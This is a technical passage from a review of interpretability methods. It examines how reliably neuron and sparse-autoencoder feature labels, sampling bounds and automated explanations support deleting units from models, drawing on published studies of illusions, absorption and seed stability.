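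A common remedy is to add some random inputs to the top examples before scoring a name. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether such scores respond to obvious mistakes by replacing the correct concept labels with a set that was much too narrow or much too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five of 18 metrics passed both tests, including the correlation between the concept and the unit's activation. Scoring only the top examples failed, and so did scoring a mixture of top and random ones. The researchers also advise testing a name on data that wasn't used to choose it, which people usually don't do when they name a unit from its top examples.

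### Simplified models that mislead on new inputs

Top-activating examples represent a unit by the few inputs that activate it most. Researchers also simplify a model by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the simplified model still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. The experiment is directly relevant to deletion because keeping a few directions means removing all the others on every input.

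Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. An attention head does this by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to determine which earlier tokens it reads. The researchers collected these vectors on 1,000 training sequences and found the directions that accounted for most of the variation. A simplified model that kept as few as four of these directions made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time, provided the arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training.

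The original model was still almost always right on new arrangements, but the simplified one differed from it considerably. The retained directions seem to have captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not the finer detail the model needed for unfamiliar sequences. An auditor who tested only familiar sequences would have concluded that the discarded directions did nothing.

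Studying a simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate the original. When Friedman and colleagues forced the head to read only its highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on every test except sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better.

A similar gap appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. Reducing a head's queries and keys to a few directions changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, especially when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. When one head was simplified, the model matched the original's predictions of such names 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% of the time in a language it wasn't trained on. Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket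 comes next.

Including unfamiliar inputs when choosing the directions might close some of these gaps. But a feature can matter for the output while accounting for little of the variation in the activations, so a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation may discard it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network trained to report an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two largest components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it stayed at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. All of these models are small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part of a model at a time.

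### How far the result extends

The BERT study covers only sentence vectors from the final layer of one older model. Bolukbasi and colleagues believe the illusion also occurs in layers 2 and 7, but they examined those layers only informally. The neurons they studied are entries in a layer's output. Values inside an MLP block may be more natural units. They also deleted nothing, so the study does not show how much BERT relies on any of these directions.

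Nobody appears to have rerun the experiment on a current language model, though recent studies of newer models are consistent with its result. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, one to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and one to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third had a high automated interpretability score, 0.93, even though it had more than one meaning. To allow for multiple meanings, *NeuronScope* (2026) collects strong examples from both chat logs and web text, and counts how many concepts each neuron has instead of looking for one.

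*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measured how much the choice of inputs matters. The study generated Python prompts containing a given construct, such as a for loop, and calculated how strongly each neuron of the code model OpenCoder-1.5B responded to it. Regenerating the prompts from the same distribution changed the responses slightly, and Wilam used the size of that change as a unit of noise. Changing the proportions of the surrounding features, which include variable names and nesting, moved the responses by a median of 2.34 units. All the prompts were short pieces of Python, which differ from each other much less than Quora questions differ from novels.

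Some neurons do seem to keep their meaning. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 method that builds a description from a neuron's strongest examples and predicts where else the neuron will be active. In the unusual type of transformer it was designed for, the predictions were accurate in early layers and became gradually worse in later ones. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token. These neurons may be more consistent than most because their function is so specific. Each set of top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

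Other forms of stability are easy to mistake for consistency across kinds of text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that more than 80% of the neurons whose activations were highly correlated across five separately trained models remained so at later stages of training, which is a form of reproducibility.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resampled an image dataset 100 times and recorded how often a neuron received the same name. The method reveals names that depend on a few examples drawn by chance, and under certain assumptions it yields a set of names that probably includes the right one. One assumption is that the dataset is a random sample of the inputs that matter. If an auditor resampled only the Quora questions, neuron 221 could be named a "song title" neuron every time.

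## What a small sample can establish, and how auditors read it

An auditor who has named a unit needs to know how often it is active on inputs that lack the named concept. The auditor can estimate this by drawing some of the unit's activations at random and checking each one for the concept. An activation without the concept is a counterexample to the name, and the counterexample rate, q, is 1 minus the unit's precision. Even if the sample contains no counterexamples, q may be above zero, and the sample size determines how high it could plausibly be.

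### The bound for a clean sample

Each random activation shows the concept with probability 1 − q, so n independent activations all show it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above this limit, a clean sample of n would occur less than 5% of the time. The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

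| Random activations, all showing the concept | 95% upper limit on the counterexample rate | Chance of missing a second use that makes up 1% of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

Ten clean examples are therefore compatible with a name that is wrong a quarter of the time. The flattery unit described earlier has a precision of 90%, and the other 10% of its activations are on condolence letters. An auditor who reads 20 random activations has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no condolence letters. If condolence letters made up only 1% of the activations, that chance would be 82%.

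Even this limit does not apply to top-activating examples, because its derivation requires every activation to be equally likely to be selected. The unit from the previous section is active on 100 song questions and, more weakly, on 10,000 dated events, so its top 20 examples are all songs. An auditor who treated them as a random sample would conclude that at most 14% of the unit's activations are counterexamples to "songs", when 99% are.

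The draws also have to be independent, because twenty activations from a single wedding speech are closer to one observation than to twenty. The auditor also has to recognise counterexamples. If the auditor notices only a fraction d of them, a clean sample limits dq instead of q, and the limit on q becomes about 3/(dn). An auditor who mistakes half the condolence letters for flattery needs 600 clean activations instead of 300 to get the limit down to 1%.

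The limit no longer applies when deployment differs from the data the auditor sampled. Suppose an auditor checks 300 activations from last year's requests, finds no counterexamples, and concludes that q is at most 1%. If the requests that produce counterexamples become ten times as common and nothing else changes, the odds of a counterexample rise from at most 1:99 to at most 10:99, which raises the limit to about 9%. The sample gives no limit for kinds of requests that did not occur last year.

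An auditor who checks many units is also likely to see some unreliable names pass by luck. If 1,000 units have names that are each wrong on 26% of activations, about 50 will pass a ten-example check. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes a similar point about searches through thousands of dictionary features, many of which will appear by chance to correlate with whatever the researcher is looking for.

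### Sampling by strength and by kind of input

An auditor can learn more from the same number of examples by dividing the activations into groups, such as by strength, and drawing from each (stratified sampling). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the model that writes a feature's description up to ten top-activating examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. Even the strongest quarter of the song unit's activations is 96% dated events, so this scheme would produce ten songs and about 20 dated events, making the second meaning hard to overlook.

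Sampling separately from each kind of input helps when a unit's second use is concentrated in one rare kind. Suppose an auditor sorts requests into ten kinds and draws two of the unit's activations from each. If condolence letters are one of the kinds, two of them are certain to appear, even if they make up only 1% of activations. Twenty simple random draws would miss them 82% of the time. But the auditor has to think of the category beforehand, and a second use spread evenly over all ten kinds is as easy to miss as with simple random draws.

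A stratified sample overrepresents the rare kinds, so the auditor has to weight the results to get an overall figure:

precision = Σ_g w_g p_g

Here p_g is the unit's precision on inputs of kind g, and w_g is the share of the unit's activations that come from that kind in deployment. Suppose the auditor of the flattery unit draws ten activations from condolence letters and ten from everything else. Only the second ten show flattery, which is half the sample, but weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give the correct estimate of 90%. After the funeral homes sign up, the weights become 0.53 and 0.47, and the same 20 examples give the new precision of 47%. The auditor only has to count the new requests, as long as the unit still behaves the same way within each kind.

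### When a rare second use matters

A counterexample rate of 1% may sound acceptable, but the flattery unit is active on 20,000 requests in every million, so 1% is 200 requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm in each case. Let b be the benefit of removing the unit's contribution where the concept is present, and h the harm of removing it from a counterexample. The deletion does more good than harm only if

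(1 − q) b > q h, or h/b < (1 − q)/q

With n clean activations and q at its upper limit, the right-hand side is roughly n/3. Twenty clean examples can therefore justify a deletion if the harm is at most about six times the benefit, and 300 can justify it up to about 100 times. That may be enough for the condolence letters. But suppose the 200 requests came from frightened patients, and the unit made the assistant's advice to call an ambulance sound urgent. The benefit of removing a compliment from a sales email would be very small compared with the harm of weakening that advice. If the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean activations. The rule is cautious because the true rate is probably below the upper limit, but a clean sample can't show how far below.

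### How people judge small samples

People with statistical training also expect too much of small samples. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) questioned 84 people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. They described an experiment on 20 subjects that had confirmed a theory with a significant result (z = 2.23), and asked how likely a further group of ten was to give a significant result by itself. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable estimate is about 48%, and only nine of the 84 answered between 40% and 60%.

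Another question described a study of 100 people in which 27 of 190 correlations were significant. Respondents estimated that 18 of the 27 would be significant again in a repeat with 40 people, while Tversky and Kahneman considered eight to ten a generous estimate. They proposed that people expect any two random samples to look alike because they regard each one as a small copy of its population.

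When samples did differ, respondents tended to look for a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists to advise a student who had repeated an experiment on 20 animals and got a weaker result in the same direction. The most popular advice, from 30 of 77 respondents, was to find an explanation for the difference, even though it was well within chance. The study tested psychologists' judgments of experiments, but an auditor with the same habits would be too confident that a unit's next 20 activations will resemble the first 20, and might explain away an odd one instead of counting it.

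Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, let people delete parts of a real model. They recruited 25 researchers and students with some knowledge of machine learning and gave each a classifier that used about 6,460 words and short phrases to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative. Each participant decided whether to keep or delete 56 words, one at a time. The screen showed the word in ten randomly chosen snippets, along with the classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) with and without the word, measured on 100 reviews set aside for this.

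Participants deleted an average of 28 words. On the 100 reviews they could monitor, the average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.230). Participants therefore saw a clear improvement that did not reliably carry over to other reviews. They also relied more on their own sense of a word than on the scores. In a statistical model of their choices, the emotional strength of the word had about three times the weight of the change in F1. The same preference appeared among 100 crowdworkers who judged words using invented scores.

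To see whether the result was specific to this task, Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 editing sessions with different datasets, algorithms and editing strategies. None of the strategies, including plain deletion, had a reliable effect overall. Edits helped slightly on movie reviews and hurt slightly on tweets and email. Wu and colleagues warn against applying this to other kinds of editing, and ablation differs in two ways. The participants deleted words from a classifier's input, which are much easier to interpret than internal units. The classifier was also retrained after every deletion, so it could adapt to the loss, whereas a model with an ablated unit is usually not retrained.

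People also overrate how well they understand a model after seeing explanations of individual predictions. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 40 supervised participants and 107 unsupervised crowdworkers. Most had no practical experience with AI. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the default risk and coloured cells showing how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered it. Participants could call up more requests and invent their own. They then rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, wrote down how they thought it worked, and answered eight questions about what it would predict.

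| | Supervised participants | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Self-rated understanding after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of eight | 2.85 | 2.66 |
| Correct answers expected from guessing | 1.86 | 1.86 |

Participants had learned only enough to get about one more answer right than they would have by guessing. Writing out an explanation alone lowered the supervised group's rating to 3.95, while the crowdworkers' ratings hardly moved until they saw their results. Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and some built a general rule from a few fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are a high risk, but missed another contributing factor. Some also found it hard to tell when an unusual case justified a general conclusion. Disappointment at a low mark may explain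 part of the fall in ratings, and interpretability researchers should do better than lay users. But a neuron's top examples are the same kind of local evidence, and the BERT study's annotators, who differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, received no test results to correct them.

### How language models judge them

Language models now write most descriptions of units in large studies. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern, using GPT-4 to audit GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, which saw only the description, then predicted the neuron's activation on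 each token of other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average in layer 10, for instance, was 0.147. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

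Huang and colleagues, who found an average precision of only 50%, drew their 300 neurons from those scoring at least 0.8, a group they put at about 1,700. Within this group, neurons with higher scores from GPT-4 did not have more accurate descriptions (the correlation was −0.1). They explain how a bad description can get a perfect score. Each score used ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" but not on "2001", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to both years. Only a text containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

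Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. In one task, GPT-2 XL had to name the capital of a country. The researchers took neurons that GPT-4 had described as responding to locations, replaced their values with those from a sentence about a different country, and checked whether the model now gave that country's capital. They ran similar tests with numbers and verb tenses. Except in the number tests, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words had a far larger effect on every task, so the model did contain more influential neurons than the ones chosen by description.

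An auditor using these descriptions to decide what to delete could therefore have done about as well by choosing at random. The result applies to neurons in one old model, where a concept may be spread over hundreds of neurons, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of dictionary features, found that stronger language models write better descriptions and that showing them more examples also helps, at a higher cost. Even so, many of the inaccurate descriptions in its tests had very low purity, meaning that the features' strong activations were not specific to the concept described.

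Many of the errors are labels that are too broad. Bills and colleagues noticed this in 2023, and *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports the same tendency in dictionary features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose public label was about web development instructions. Texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature, which responded instead to the programming language Dart. Another feature, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. If a company deleted the first feature to stop a model from giving web development advice, the model would lose its ability to help with Dart but still give most of that advice.

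Activating examples cannot show that a feature's label is too broad, and random inactive texts rarely do. Suppose a feature that is active only on text about Dart is labeled "web development". A recipe would not reveal the error, because it fits neither description. A JavaScript tutorial would, because the label predicts activity but the feature is inactive. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* selects inactive sentences that resemble the activating ones for this purpose. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 texts per feature on which that feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

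The choice of examples can matter more than the choice of auditor. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored sets of about 250 dictionary features in two language models, using four common scoring methods and changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, agreement was below 0.2 for three of the four methods and at most 0.35 for the fourth. When they used a different model to write the descriptions, agreement for the most stable method was 0.75 in one language model and 0.85 in the other.

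For the same three methods, the ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another no more than chance would predict. The average score over all features barely changed and the descriptions still looked similar, so neither would have alerted an auditor. Agreement can also be low because features differ little from each other, so individual scores are not necessarily wildly wrong. But an auditor who deletes the units whose descriptions score best would pick different units after another draw.

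### Whether more examples solve the problem

Automated auditors can reduce sampling error by reading more examples. At ten seconds per example, a person needs more than eight hours to read the 3,000 activations that would bring the limit down to 0.1% for one unit. A language model can read that many for each of thousands of units. Bills and colleagues chose to use 20 examples per neuron, and using more has become much easier as models have become cheaper and more capable.

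Errors of judgement do not shrink in the same way. When Huang and colleagues checked the test sentences that GPT-3.5 had generated or labelled, over 95% were valid, which is good enough for estimating a precision near 50%. But if a model wrongly flags even 2% of activations as counterexamples, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 60 false alarms, so even a perfect unit will appear to have counterexamples. People can recheck those 60, but missed counterexamples are more dangerous because nothing marks them for rechecking. If the model always mistakes the warmth of a condolence letter for flattery, then d is zero for those letters, and three million examples would be no better than 20 for finding them. A person therefore also has to check a random selection of the activations that the model approved, ideally from every kind of input.

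Automated auditors can also write new inputs, an advantage that does not depend on sample size. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 to propose counterexamples and then revise each description based on how the neuron responded to them. *SAGE* (2025) goes further, with an agent that proposes several explanations of a feature, tests them and refines them over many rounds. Inputs written by an agent are not random draws from deployment, so a search that finds nothing puts no limit on q. But a search can find a use that was missing from the sampled data, and if removing the unit would cause enough harm in that case, a single such discovery is reason not to delete it everywhere.

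## Whether dictionary features hold one concept across inputs

The superposition hypothesis holds that a network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share neurons. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would separate these concepts. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few directions, called dictionary features. Because only a few concepts should be in use on any one token, these directions might match the ones the network uses. If SAEs worked perfectly, each feature would carry one concept on every input, and an auditor could delete a feature with much more confidence than a neuron.

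Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explained each unit and predicted its activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for features. Some features also kept their meaning across very different inputs. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function arguments, but not on the same misspelling in walking directions. When the researchers forced this feature to a large negative value, the model predicted the output a faulty program would have produced without its bug. Another feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, was active on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

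These results are better evidence of consistency than a list of top examples from one corpus, because the researchers changed the kind of input. But they chose features with straightforward interpretations for close study and did not present them as typical.

### Precision and weak activations

Anthropic's first large study of dictionary features, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), used a one-layer language model. Its precision checks covered features that should respond to a definite set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. For these features, the researchers could calculate how likely those tokens were, relative to the rest of the vocabulary, at each activation strength. This calculation doesn't work for an abstract concept, which has no fixed list of tokens.

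For the 2024 study, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 if the feature's name was irrelevant to the text to 3 if it cleanly described the activating words. The strongest activations all fitted the name well, but weaker activations received lower ratings, as in the 2023 study. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on assembly instructions that described which holes to put parts through.

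Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for weak activations, which have different consequences for deletion. If a weak activation reflects uncertainty about whether the concept is present, removing it is roughly what the auditor wants. If it comes from overlap with another concept's direction, removing it damages that other concept. They were not too concerned about very weak activations, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

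A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that weak activations are far more common. Its author estimated by eye from the published graph that fewer than 10% of the bridge feature's activations were strong enough to justify its name, and that the median activation was irrelevant to the bridge. Both sides can be right. Suppose that 10 of a feature's 100 activations have strength 10 and fit its name, while the other 90 have strength 1 and do not. Its precision is 10%, but the activations that fit account for 100 of the 190 units of total strength, or 53%. Zero ablation would make the ten large changes the auditor intended, along with 90 small unintended ones.

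Whether the small changes matter depends on what later layers do with them. One commenter on the post argued that the model would lose some ability if the code-error feature were deleted and other computations used its weak activations. An auditor can avoid this by ablating the feature only where its activation is above a cut-off. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding weak activations down to zero made features more specific without greatly increasing the reconstruction error. Rounding moves the weak content into the error term, which ablation leaves in place.

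Measuring precision in a real model is difficult because nobody has a list of the concepts it uses. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations instead. Each is a list of 768 numbers, the sum of a few directions from a known set of 16,384. Some directions tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies like "dog" and "golden retriever", in which the specific direction occurs only with the general one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features on this data, paired each feature with the closest true direction, and checked when the feature and the direction were each active.

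The best design reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. A feature with 88% precision and 88% sensitivity would have this score. If it were active on 20,000 requests in a million, as the flattery unit is, 2,400 of those 20,000 would not contain its concept. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common directions, so the activations contained the information needed to do better.

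SAEs that activated more features per input also had higher sensitivity but lower precision. The same trade-off appears in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, where Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for features that track the first letter of a word (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). Changing the number of active features therefore lets a developer choose which kind of error to have more of, but it does not remove both. The synthetic scores may not carry over to language models, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose the number of directions and the amount of correlation without knowing the true values.

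### Sensitivity to similar texts

Templeton and colleagues mostly did not measure sensitivity because they saw no unbiased way to generate text about a concept. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model imitate examples that activate a feature. They applied this test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they used ten of the examples that activated it most strongly and five others, sampled with a preference for stronger activations.

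Only 6% of the highly interpretable features were inactive on at least half of their new texts. Eight were inactive on all of them. Three of these eight may have stayed inactive because of a flaw in the test. Their new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, so those words had no earlier context.

The human ratings reported earlier suggest that most of the other failures are genuine. The raters, who did not know where each text came from, judged only one of 62 failed texts to be unrelated to its feature. However, they rated only those 62 texts and 24 real examples.

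The larger uncertainty is about the features that Tian and colleagues discarded before the test, when they kept only 2,061 of 10,000. To be kept, a feature had to be active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and to activate again on at least 90% of its examples after they were cut to about ten tokens on either side. An auditor who wants to suppress a rare but dangerous behaviour is likely to be interested in the discarded features.

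Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, which have more features. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, so the failure rate roughly doubled. The gap remained when Tian and colleagues accounted for how often features were active. The averages cover only features that passed their filter, which removed 51% of the features from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the wider ones. In a collection of smaller SAEs, sensitivity also fell with width in all seven designs they tried.

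Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested paraphrases instead of new texts. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep the k highest-scoring features on each input and set the rest to zero. A feature near the cut-off can drop out because a rewording slightly raises the scores of other features, even if its concept is still present. In one case, where the SAE kept 128 features, a paraphrase moved a feature from 128th to 155th and made it inactive. Across all the active features examined, those closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6% of the time.

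For features active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, average sensitivity in GPT-2 was 0.645 when the SAE kept 32 features active, 0.591 when it kept 64 and 0.497 when it kept 128. With that number fixed, the SAE's width made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity fell with width and rose slightly with the number of active features.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained their SAEs on single tokens but measured sensitivity on the average activation over a whole text, which SAEs don't normally receive as input. They also looked only at TopK SAEs, while the largest SAEs in the other study used a separate threshold for each feature. It isn't yet clear whether a developer should prefer more or fewer active features.

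Some of the lost activations may also be legitimate, because a feature that tracks a particular word should become inactive when a paraphrase removes that word. But if a company deletes a flattery feature that becomes inactive when a user rewords a request, the deletion has no effect on the reworded request.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting can cause low sensitivity more systematically than a crowded cut-off does. A general feature in a small SAE often splits into specific ones in a larger SAE. For example, "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found two features for words beginning with L, one for capital L and one for lower-case. Splitting is fairly harmless if the auditor notices it, since deleting both features removes the whole concept. But an auditor who finds only the capital-letter feature will leave the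 lower-case words untouched.

Absorption is harder to notice because the dictionary still has a general feature that seems to cover the whole concept. On certain inputs, however, that feature is inactive and a more specific one represents the concept instead. Chanin and colleagues attribute this to the penalty that keeps most features at zero.

To see how, let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Leaving out everything else about the two words, the model's activation is s on "snake" and s + w on "short". An SAE with two features can reproduce both activations exactly in either of these ways:

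| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general feature | s | s |
| Its strength on "snake" | 1 | 1 |
| Its strength on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| Direction of the specific feature | w | (s + w)/√2 |
| Its strength on "short" | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Total strength on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction of "short" is s + w in both cases, but the absorbed version has a lower total strength and one active feature instead of two. Training therefore favours it. The SAE can easily learn to switch the general feature off on this one word. If the weights that compute the feature's strength are s − w and the offset is zero, the strength is

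on "snake": (s − w) · s = 1

on "short": (s − w) · (s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0

Suppose an auditor sees "snake", "sofa" and "summer" among the top examples, names the feature "starts with S" and deletes it. The ablation removes s on "snake" but subtracts nothing on "short", so the activation there is still s + w. The model loses information about the first letter for most words beginning with S but keeps it for "short".

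Deleting the specific feature as well would remove what remains of the letter, but it would subtract all of s + w, so the model would also lose the word "short". An auditor who wants to delete only the specific feature has the same problem. The feature's examples all contain the word "short", so they don't show that it also carries the first letter. Projecting out s would leave w on "short", as desired, but like any projection it would also alter every other input that has a component along s.

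Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in an artificial setting with four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one direction occurred only with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general direction into the feature for the specific one. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy.

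The example of "short" comes from an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to track words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A second feature, active on variants of that word, pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature did on other words, so it supplied a similar amount of the first-letter signal.

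To check that the model used this signal, Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the first letter of "short" and measured how far the correct letter's logit exceeded the average of the other letters. Ablating the second feature reduced this margin far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature and ablated the rest, the effect was no longer significant. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a feature that an auditor would have named "short".

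They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for two other small models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which one specific feature accounts for nearly all of the effect and the general feature is completely inactive. All the measurements concern first letters, for which anyone can check the right answer. But absorption requires only that one concept always occurs with another, which is true of many concepts an auditor might want to delete.

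The invented flattery unit, for example, is inactive on 12,000 of the 30,000 requests with flattery, possibly because of absorption. An SAE might have a separate feature for praising business plans that also carries the general flattery direction. Deleting the unit would then fail specifically on requests about business plans rather than at random, and a test set without such requests would not reveal the failure.

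### The same feature in another training run

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random values, which are set by a number called the seed. An auditor may then wonder whether a feature belongs to the model or only to one training run. Li (2026) studied this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* by comparing deletions.

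The study used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are networks that turn an image into a set of vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. Every sampled feature received one match in each of the other SAEs, chosen so that matched directions were as close as possible overall. Li then ablated the feature, separately ablated its match, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output on images that the SAEs had not seen:

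error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from removing the original feature, δ′ is the change from removing its match, and the sums run over the images. A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25, meaning that δ and δ′ differed by at most half the size of δ.

| Setting | Matched pairs that passed, out of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four other SAEs, out of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
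| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

When Li matched features to SAEs whose directions stayed random, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed, so matching alone does not explain the agreement. But a similar direction does not guarantee that a pair passes. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs that were closely aligned in both the directions they add and the weights that determine their strengths still failed. The percentages also depend on the limit of 0.25. With a limit of 0.1, the share in the third setting falls from 70% to 61%, and with 0.5 it rises to 75%.

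A feature can reappear across runs without representing one concept across inputs, and a feature that appears in only one run might still respond to a single concept on every input. Li tried to use the outlines of labelled objects in the images to check whether features that passed also kept their meaning, but more than nine in ten features matched no object well enough to be named. All the images came from one collection of photographs, so the study did not test whether an ablation has the same effect on a different kind of picture.

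If a developer maintaining an edited model retrains the SAE and deletes the feature nearest to the original, the effect may differ from that of the original deletion. It usually did in two of the three settings, so the developer has to repeat the tests on the new feature.

Changing the size of the SAE can have a similar effect. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares 22 safety-related features that Anthropic listed from its SAE of 1 million features with the list from its SAE of 34 million. Only seven had a counterpart in the second list. The published lists may be incomplete, so some of the other 15 may exist in the larger SAE without appearing on its list. One commenter put the chance of finding at least some of them at 80%.

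### Whether better designs reduce these faults

Defenders of SAEs can reply that most of these faults come from particular training methods, and that newer methods reduce them. Absorption, for example, occurs because moving a general concept into specific features lowers the SAE's training loss. A Matryoshka SAE reduces this advantage. Its loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries, the smallest of which contains only the first few features. That dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only those features, so the early features tend to represent general concepts and stay active when those concepts are present.

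Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 score of 0.88 in the tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, well below the trained classifiers' 0.974. In the standard test, they recovered the true directions better than the other designs but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The design with the best reconstruction, Matching Pursuit, which picks its active features one after another, did poorly at identifying the true directions. An auditor therefore shouldn't choose an SAE by its reconstruction error alone. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also fell as they became wider.

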